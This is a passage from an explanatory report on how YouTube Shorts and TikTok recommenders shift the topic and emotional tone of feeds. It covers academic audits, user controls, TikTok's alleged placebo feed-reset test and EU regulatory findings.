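Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*. They collected 2,124 Shorts about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, 281 about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, and 2,137 from general categories such as pets, sport and comedy. For each Short, a program opened a browser with no login or viewing history and scrolled through 50 recommendations. It did this three times, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to a minute in the third. This produced 685,842 videos in total.

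The language model GPT-4o used each video's title and transcript to label its tone as joy, sadness, anger, fear or neutral. The South China Sea videos were mostly neutral or angry. At the first recommendation, joy rose markedly while anger and neutral fell, and the trend continued further down the feed. The Taiwan videos were mostly neutral at first, and joy rose there too after the first few recommendations. Relevance to the original subject fell even faster, almost to zero at the first recommendation whatever the watch time, and entertainment took the subject's place.

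Cakmak and colleagues plot the change in tone but don't list the values. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, from the same research group at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, gives figures for Shorts about the South China Sea. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average anger score began at about 0.3 and levelled off just under 0.2. Joy rose almost five times as much as on longer YouTube videos.

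The labels are rough. GPT-4o correctly labelled about 62% of a standard set of Reddit comments and 72% of a set of written dialogues, and there was no labelled set of Shorts to test it on. Most of the Shorts in *Efficient Data Retrieval* had music and no speech, so many labels probably depend on little more than a title. Headlines about naval standoffs and titles of prank videos differ in style, which could exaggerate the jump in joy.

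Adverts also affect the result. When the program watched every video for up to a minute, YouTube inserted an advert in about every fifth position, and anger dipped at each one. But anger also fell in the 3-second and 15-second sessions, so adverts can't be the main cause.

The change of subject is much more certain, because it also shows up in the pictures. In *Unpacking Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts by Analyzing Thumbnails*, Cakmak and Agarwal used a language model to describe the preview images of about 100,300 Shorts. By the fifth recommendation, ships and maps had largely given way to crafts, gaming, dancing, pets and memes. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) compared frames from 11,000 videos and measured how widely they were spread in an embedding. The spread grew from 4 among the starting videos to 89 among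 the recommended ones for the South China Sea, and from 13 to 60 for general videos. These numbers describe only what the videos look like, and a frame of a dog could come from a funny video or a very sad one.

The change is slower on longer videos. *Efficient Data Retrieval* followed the top five recommendations beside each video, then the top five beside each of those, and so on. Anger fell in the titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. Neutral language increased in all of these except the comments, and joy rose gradually.

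*Multilingual Analysis of YouTube's Recommendation System*, by Onyepunuka, Alassad and colleagues, found that joy was the most prominent emotion in recommendations that began with videos about Cheng Ho, a 15th-century Chinese admiral. This is weak evidence of drift, because the stories China promotes about him are already cheerful. The paper also describes a German audit by Heuer and colleagues in which recommendations that began with political videos moved from sadness to happiness.

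Cakmak's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal Analysis of Content Drift and Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Recommendations*, draws much of this work together. It argues that the drift builds up over a sequence of recommendations, and that on longer videos the topic, emotional tone and moral framing all move away from the starting video. If they move together, the change in tone may follow from the change in topic. A feed that replaces videos about warships with videos about puppies becomes less angry even if the recommender has no information about anger. To separate the two changes, researchers would have to check whether the remaining videos about the South China Sea also became more cheerful.

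Apart from the German audit, all these studies come from the same group and use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Cheerful, or just ordinary?

The results for general videos cast some doubt on Cakmak and colleagues' conclusion that Shorts systematically favours joyful or neutral content. These videos were mostly joyful or neutral from the start, and the mix of tones stayed stable over all 50 recommendations. A recommender that favoured videos because they were joyful should have made these feeds more joyful too, although there was less room for an increase.

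A simpler explanation is that videos about a territorial dispute are unusually angry, so almost any move towards ordinary content makes the feed calmer. If this is right, a feed that starts with unusually cheerful videos should become less cheerful. COSMOS Research Center's *The Role of YouTube Algorithms and Creator Patterns in Shaping Human Behavior* describes a similar pattern with exercise. In a sample of 84,816 Shorts, recommendations converged on activities of moderate intensity, whatever the viewer had watched first.

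The ordinary content that these feeds drift towards is probably whatever is popular. In the Shorts audit, views, likes and comments all rose sharply at the first recommendation. Keijzer and colleagues also found that view counts, but not sentiment, predict how often YouTube recommends a video. If the most popular Shorts are mostly light entertainment, a recommender that promotes popular videos will produce a cheerful feed without measuring mood.

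An independent study supports part of this. In *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, Huang and Yang (2024) analysed more than 1.7 million pairs of videos collected in 2019. Each pair was a video and the first one YouTube recommended after it to a viewer with no history. YouTube was more likely to recommend entertainment after news than news after entertainment. They used a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one, to estimate where viewers would end up. On average, YouTube was about three times as likely to recommend entertainment as news.

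A simplified version with only two categories and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 15% of news videos lead to entertainment and 5% of entertainment videos lead to news. In the long run, the share of news is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.15} = 25\%$$

whichever category the viewer started with. Small differences at each step can therefore remove most of the news from a feed. Huang and Yang didn't measure tone, and YouTube has changed a great deal since 2019.

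### When cooking replaces the climate

Unlike the Shorts tests, the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues used accounts that expressed a preference. Each of the 32 accounts described earlier, eight per subject, started with 25 videos on one polarising subject and went on liking videos about both that subject and cooking.

| Subject | Videos under its ten most common hashtags | Videos on the subject in the feeds |
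|---|---|---|
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 |
| Vaccines | 22.3 million | 126 |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 |
| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 |

(An appendix to the paper lists lower totals, such as 3,010 for politics, but the subjects come in the same order.)

Politics soon made up about 60 to 80% of the feed and stayed there, with cooking at about 25%. In the feeds for the other three subjects, cooking gradually took over. Another 32 accounts started with 25 cooking videos as well as the 25 polarising ones, and cooking dominated their feeds from early on. Watching 25 more polarising videos after the third day made little difference.

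Pecher and colleagues call this a neutralising effect, but the accounts contributed to it by liking every cooking video they saw. Cooking is also far more common than any of the other subjects, with about 178 million videos under its top hashtags, so the accounts had many more chances to show interest in it than in a rarer subject such as climate.

But popularity can't explain the whole table. Vaccines had over two thirds as many hashtagged videos as politics but appeared about a fortieth as often. Flat earth had half as many as climate change and appeared more than a hundred times as often. Hashtag totals build up over years, and many of the vaccine videos may date from the pandemic, so there could be far fewer recent ones than the table suggests. Even so, TikTok probably treats some subjects differently. While preparing their searches, the researchers found that TikTok often blocked queries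 about climate change, with a message that the topic was unavailable because of its nature.

The audit measured topic and stance, not emotional tone, and it used "neutral" to mean uncontroversial. A climate video can be hopeful, and a cooking video can be sad if it is about a dead grandmother's recipes. The feeds may well have become more cheerful, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures.

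Political feeds can stay hostile in tone. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes accounts that started with partisan videos and watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the imbalance.

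### How a feed can be calmer and angrier at once

The Shorts researchers compared each feed with the video it started from. Habib and Nithyanand instead compared feeds with those of control accounts, and found that YouTube accounts that kept choosing angry videos got angrier recommendations. The same feed can give opposite results in these two comparisons.

Suppose a recommender mixes what is popular with what the account seems to want:

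$$s = (1-\lambda)\,d + \lambda\,t$$

Here $s$ is the angry share of the feed, $d$ is the angry share of the default feed, $t$ is the angry share the feed would have if it followed the account's behaviour completely, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that behaviour. Suppose $d$ is 10%, $t$ is 70%, and 30% of the starting videos are angry. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the feed is 16% angry, much calmer than the starting videos but still angrier than a control account's feed. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the feed is 40% angry, angrier than both the starting videos and the control feed. The feed becomes angrier than the starting videos once $\lambda$ exceeds a third.

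This model is far simpler than a real recommender, but it shows why the starting videos matter so much. In a test that starts with angry videos, the feed can easily become more cheerful, while a feed that starts with cheerful or mixed videos has more room to become negative. For example, the AutoLike accounts whose feeds grew sadder had started with fresh feeds, which were presumably not full of sad videos.

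It also shows why the taste a viewer expresses matters. In the main Shorts audit, the program watched every video for the same length of time, so even a minute per video showed no preference for angry videos over cheerful ones. The audit's conclusion that watch time doesn't stop the drift therefore applies to a viewer who watches everything equally, which few people do. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* objects more broadly that automated visits lack the real viewing histories YouTube relies on, so it is doubtful how well they represent what people see.

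### Does a stronger signal reverse the drift?

Perhaps a feed drifts towards whatever is popular when a viewer's signals of interest are weak, and amplifies those signals when they are strong. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) is the closest test of this. For each of four subjects, a program started from 1,000 videos and followed 50 recommendations from each, under two conditions. In one, it watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant GPT-4o rated the video's title to the subject.

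They scored each of the 50 recommendations from 0 to 2 for relevance and added up the scores, so a feed entirely about the subject would total about 100.

| Subject | Everything for 3 seconds | Relevant videos for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| South China Sea | 5.06 | 5.75 |

A selective viewer got about twice as much content about Russia and two and a half times as much about China, but the preference made almost no difference for the South China Sea. The Russia and China results support the idea that a clear preference can counteract the drift towards popular content. But the preference didn't reverse the drift, since even the best score was only about a sixth of the maximum.

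A shortage of relevant videos may explain this. When Cakmak and Agarwal searched for Shorts about the South China Sea for their study of thumbnails, their first set of keywords returned only 1,210. A viewer who rarely encounters a relevant video has few chances to watch one for longer. The scoring also favours broad subjects, since a video about Russian food might count as somewhat relevant to Russia but not to the war.

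Other results fit this explanation less well. Pecher and colleagues' climate accounts sent strong signals at the start but still got only six videos. The AutoLike account that liked sad videos on every subject also sent a repeated signal, but its feed got no sadder than the control's. A strong signal may be necessary for amplification, but it isn't always sufficient. The platform also has to recognise the preference, have enough suitable videos, and be willing to recommend them.

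Recommendations for signed-out YouTube viewers became calmer in *Efficient Data Retrieval* but were very angry in Habib and Nithyanand's audit, although YouTube had no account history in either case. The results probably differ because of how the videos were chosen. Habib and Nithyanand collected the recommendations shown beside videos an account had just picked for their anger, so each choice gave YouTube another angry video to base its recommendations on. In *Efficient Data Retrieval*, the researchers chose only the starting videos and then followed the first recommendation each time, so no later choice steered the recommendations back towards anger.

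An experiment on signal strength would need to vary it directly. Researchers could start many new accounts with the same mixture of angry and calm videos on one subject. Some accounts would watch both kinds for the same length of time, while others would watch the angry ones 25% longer, twice as long, or twice as long and also like them. A matching set would favour the calm videos. The researchers would repeat this with a sensitive subject, such as vaccines, and a harmless one with a similar supply of angry videos, such as football refereeing.

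If signal strength determines which way the feed drifts, anger should fall below its starting level when the preference is weak and rise above it when the preference is strong, for both subjects. If the drift comes from demotion of sensitive subjects, a stronger preference should make the football feeds angrier but have little effect on the vaccine feeds. If the platform favours calm videos because they are calm, a preference for them should change the feed more than an equally strong preference for angry ones, even after allowing for how common each kind is.

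### Is a more cheerful feed harmless?

A quick return to pets and crafts is probably welcome to somebody who clicked on an upsetting video by accident. Many people open Shorts mainly to be entertained, and those who want news can search for it or get it elsewhere. Losing a subject matters more when the user chose it. A person who has liked 25 videos about climate change and then sees almost none for two weeks has lost something they asked for, even if they enjoy the recipes that replace them.

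Some news should make people angry. *Efficient Data Retrieval* warns that a feed with less anger could hide important information, such as news of rising military tension near Taiwan. Huang and Yang worry about people with little interest in politics. If entertainment keeps replacing the little news they come across, they may know too little to take part in public life or argue for their own interests. This is a reasonable concern, but neither study measured what viewers knew or whether they found the news elsewhere.

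The TikTok audit shows that a drift towards harmless subjects can also remove useful corrections. Accounts that started with videos debunking the flat-earth theory got an average of only eight videos on the subject in 15 days. Accounts that started with videos promoting the theory got many more, and most of those promoted it too. The pattern for vaccines was closer to what a health official might want, since accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos got an average of two.

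A less angry feed is not necessarily less toxic. In *Efficient Data Retrieval*, the average toxicity score, which covers insults, threats and hate speech, rose slightly on Shorts while anger fell. The average stayed close to zero, and a small number of very toxic videos caused most of the increase.

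## Can users or platforms stop the drift?

A user whose feed has turned gloomy can push a subject out of it, at least for a while. In one test on TikTok, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their number, and marking them "Not Interested" removed most of them. But no button lets users reject a mood, so someone who wants cat videos but not sad ones has to work around the controls. Platforms have more options because they can change how the recommender learns, but there is little public evidence on how well such changes would work.

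### Skipping or "Not Interested"

*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the May 2026 audit that introduced account cloning, tested three subjects: cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each one, an account searched for the subject and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the subject to the end and skipping the rest. The chosen subject made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two 1.5% each.

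The researchers then cloned the account by recording the data the app had sent to TikTok and resending it for new accounts. In a first test with cooking videos, two clones kept watching them, and 30.5% of their next videos were about cooking. The share was 16% for two clones that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for two that marked them "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking videos. At that rate, each clone had to use "Not Interested" only about ten times in 200 videos.

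The full experiment had 15 runs, five per subject. In ten of them, pressing "Not Interested" reduced the number of videos on the subject significantly more than skipping did. The other five showed no significant difference. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each video, so pressing it evidently outweighed the watch time. TikTok puts the button in the Share menu or behind a long press, so many people may not know about it.

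In the last phase, some accounts kept skipping or objecting to videos on the subject while others went back to watching them. The researchers counted a relapse if the accounts that went back got significantly more of these videos than the others.

| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

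The abstract says this happens when accounts "cease to indicate disinterest", but these accounts also watched every video on the subject that they were served. The audit therefore can't show whether an unwanted subject comes back by itself. It also had no new accounts that started watching the subject at the same point for comparison, so we can't tell whether TikTok had retained the old interest or learned it again. Learning it again within 200 videos is quite possible, judging by the bots that Baumann and colleagues ran. Accounts that didn't relapse may have seen too few videos on the subject to show much renewed interest.

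Many TikTok users say that "Not Interested" doesn't work. The researchers point out that a control can have a clear effect in an experiment and still disappoint users. For someone who sees 540 videos a day, as Chase Nasca did, 4.75% would still be about 26 videos.

### Why these controls fit tone poorly

TikTok's other controls also work by subject or source. Grover and Wang, who managed safety and content products at the company, explain that people can filter out videos by hashtag or phrase, and can use "not interested" to avoid a particular creator or sound. A filter on "sadtiktok" would miss sad videos that don't carry the tag, while one on "grief" would also hide advice for the bereaved. Blocking a sound may be the closest thing to a control for mood, because the same mournful song can accompany videos on many subjects.

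Pressing "Not Interested" on a sad cat video is as ambiguous as liking it. Suppose a user's profile in the earlier update rule is (1, 0.5), with the first number for cats and the second for sadness. If "Not Interested" counts as a failed prediction of a like, and the step size is again 0.4, one press moves the profile to about (0.67, 0.17), which reduces the interest in cats as well as the sadness. If the user then likes a cheerful cat video, the profile becomes (0.82, 0.02), which is close to what they wanted.

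So it may help to pair each objection with a like for a cheerful video on the same subject. The audit didn't test this, and it would work only if the recommender represents tone. Objecting to sad videos on every subject could easily fail on TikTok, as liking them did in the AutoLike experiment.

### Resetting the feed

TikTok also lets people refresh the feed. According to Grover and Wang, users who do this see videos as if they had just signed up, and the recommender starts learning from their new behaviour. The refresh doesn't change the accounts they follow or the filters they have set.

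In principle, a reset deals with tone as well as topic because it clears the whole profile, but the user also loses the cat videos. The feed can become sad again within a few hundred videos if the user still lingers on sad videos or still follows people who post them. It may not start out cheerful either, as Amnesty found with its new French accounts.

New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that in 2023 the company ran repeated tests in which thousands of users, including children and teenagers, received a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing. These users allegedly believed they had reset their feeds. The lawsuit also alleges that the working version made only a temporary change, although TikTok told people it would reset their recommendations. The claims became public on 7 October, and Novak Jones (2026) reports them in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature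 in experiment, New York alleges*.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court filings and says the safety of young users is a priority. A spokesperson said that, like most companies, TikTok regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in the real world.

A placebo group can be justified, because people who believe they have reset their feed may watch differently, and a placebo separates that effect from the tool's. But the state alleges that TikTok used the comparison to study how long people stayed and how much advertising revenue they brought in. It also quotes an internal message in which a product manager objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Unlike the 10% group that included Nasca, the people in these tests had asked for a different feed.

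### Telling the feed in words

A written request can be more precise than a button. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that accepts such requests. A user types something like "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model then describes each upcoming video from three still images and details such as the title and tags, and the extension compares the description with the user's requests.

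If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" request, the extension searches for suitable ones in a background tab, then watches and likes them. YouTube's recommender therefore receives signals of strong interest without the user having to watch or like the videos. The extension can also insert matching videos into the feed, and it removes videos that match an "Avoid" request before the user sees them.

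Fifteen people, recruited from a university population, used the software for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version. The other seven had a version that steered the feed once when they wrote a request, and afterwards only if they pressed a button. Videos matching "See More" requests made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of watch time for the first group, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% for the second.

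The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the comparison group's feeds improved faster from session to session. Those feeds were still behind at the end, but a longer study might find a smaller difference. The full version also prompted people to refine their requests while they watched, and they each did so 11.5 times on average. The seven people in the comparison group made one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the software was there.

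For "Avoid" requests, the two groups' feeds did not differer significantly. These are the requests that someone with a gloomy feed would mostly make. But both versions removed unwanted videos and the study had no unfiltered group, so the result doesn't show that removal failed.

Some requests about tone would be easier for such a system to handle than others. "More funny cat videos" should be fairly easy, because the extension can search for those words and like what it finds. "No sad videos" is much harder, because the software has to judge the mood of every video before it appears, using three still images and a title that leave out the voice and the music. Even for the requests in the study, which were mostly about subjects, the kind of matching that Compass uses achieved F1 scores of only about 0.68 to 0.73.

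Barua and colleagues acknowledge that some participants wanted to make requests based on style or intent, which the software may not capture. A model that processed the whole video with sound would probably do better, but it would have to finish before the user swiped. Adding only a transcript might not help, because it may contain nothing but song lyrics.

### What designers could change

TikTok already tries to limit runs of sad videos. Grover and Wang explain that its systems look for repeated themes, such as sadness, among the videos eligible for a feed, then replace some of those videos with ones on other subjects. This happens during the final selection, after the recommender has estimated what the user will respond to. The user's profile can still favour sad videos as much as before, although the user gets fewer chances to strengthen that preference.

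How much this helps depends on the rule. A ban on two sad videos in a row would still allow a feed that is half sad, while a limit of one in ten would not. TikTok's comparison with its 10% control group could show how well its rule works, but the company has not published the results. Amnesty's tests suggest that the rule is loose.

The main drawback of limiting sad videos is that it also hides people talking about recovery. Grover and Wang say experts told them that suppressing such posts can increase isolation and stigma, and that seeing how others cope can help, especially teenagers. TikTok therefore allows recovery and educational videos but limits how often it recommends them. If a feed would have contained 40 sad videos, ten of them about recovery, and the platform kept ten of the 40 at random, two or three recovery videos would remain on average. The platform could try to exempt recovery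 videos, but if its labels were as rough as those in Jamie and colleagues' audit, it would let through some harmful videos and still hide some helpful ones.

Designers could instead **store tone separately from topic**, so that each like changes the profile's estimate of preferred topics much more than its estimate of preferred mood. If the step size stayed at 0.4 for topic but fell to 0.05 for tone, a like for a sad cat video would move a blank profile to (0.2, 0.025) instead of (0.2, 0.2). It would take about eight likes for sad videos on different subjects to produce the tone score that one like produced before.

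Work by Göpfert and colleagues suggests that designers could find a direction for sadness in an embedding, but nobody appears to have tested whether separating that direction would make feeds less sad. If TikTok already personalises by topic first, as Le and colleagues suspect, the gain might be small. People who do like melancholy videos would wait longer to get them. The platform would also hold an explicit estimate of each user's preferred mood, which is sensitive information that an advertiser might want.

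Platforms could make old signals fade from the profile faster. In the numerical model, forgetting stopped chance tilts from growing but did not cancel a steady pull towards sad videos. Faster fading should therefore help most after a bad month, when the person has changed but the profile hasn't. On Nasca's inactive account, time alone apparently did not erase the old interest. But the recommender would also lose track of hobbies and objections, so someone who had marked dozens of videos about grief "Not Interested" would have to do it again. Platforms could make objections fade more slowly than likes, or tone fade more quickly than topic, but the second option requires storing tone and topic separately.

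The most ambitious change is to rank posts by what people say they value, which alters the goal of the ranking. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, a feed built this way was less angry and less sad than the engagement-based one. However, it is hard to collect enough information about what people value. Barua and colleagues note that surveys inside feeds are usually too sparse and too general to model one person's preferences, that people seldom use feed controls, and that few build their own feeds even where a platform allows it.

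Prompts during viewing could produce more answers, and they don't have to be annoying. Participants in the Compass study rated the two versions almost equally usable, at 84 and 83 out of 100. A platform might still lose watch time if people asked for less of what holds their attention. Stated preferences also aren't always reliable, since someone who asks for documentaries at noon may want comedy by midnight.

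### What the law requires

The main law on this subject is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks of their design, including the design of their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of its For You feed or taken adequate measures against them.

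The preliminary finding covers tone as well as topic. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness and isolation, alongside body image, as content that can do harm through endless repetition. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that when a user repeatedly watches or likes potentially triggering videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". The Commission treats this problem with implicit feedback as a regulatory failing.

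The Commission's case concerns repeated exposure to similar content, so it doesn't depend on spillover. That makes the case easier to prove, but it also means a remedy could miss part of the problem. If TikTok limited videos about depression and loneliness, the cooking videos in the same feed could still become sadder.

Article 38 of the Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Such a feed can't drift in response to one person's behaviour, because it doesn't use a record of that behaviour. It can still be gloomy if gloomy videos are popular, and the user loses the personalised cat videos as well as the sad ones. The option also doesn't help people who never find the setting.

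None of this has yet forced a major change to TikTok's feed. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November decision as the fifth preliminary finding against the company and notes that far-reaching consequences have yet to follow. TikTok disputes the finding, and the Commission has stressed that a preliminary finding doesn't prejudge the outcome. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

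The Commission's February finding against TikTok concerned infinite scrolling, autoplay and the personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission's July finding against TikTok concerned the protection of minors. Meta faces a similar case. *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission also reached a preliminary finding in July that Instagram and Facebook have addictive designs.

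Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that only binding design rules, not quick fixes, will make these feeds safer. She has a point, since TikTok announced its measures against repetitive sad content in 2021 and the Commission still considers its safeguards inadequate five years later. But a binding rule has to specify what platforms must do, and there is little evidence for any particular remedy. A strict limit on sad videos would be easy to write into law, but it could keep helpful videos from some of the people it was meant to protect.

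In the United States, the pressure on platforms to change comes mainly from lawsuits. TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how its platform works for teenagers there. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Meta has settled with nearly every state, agreeing to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion. Of that, $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and Snap committing to similar changes and making comparable payments to the states.
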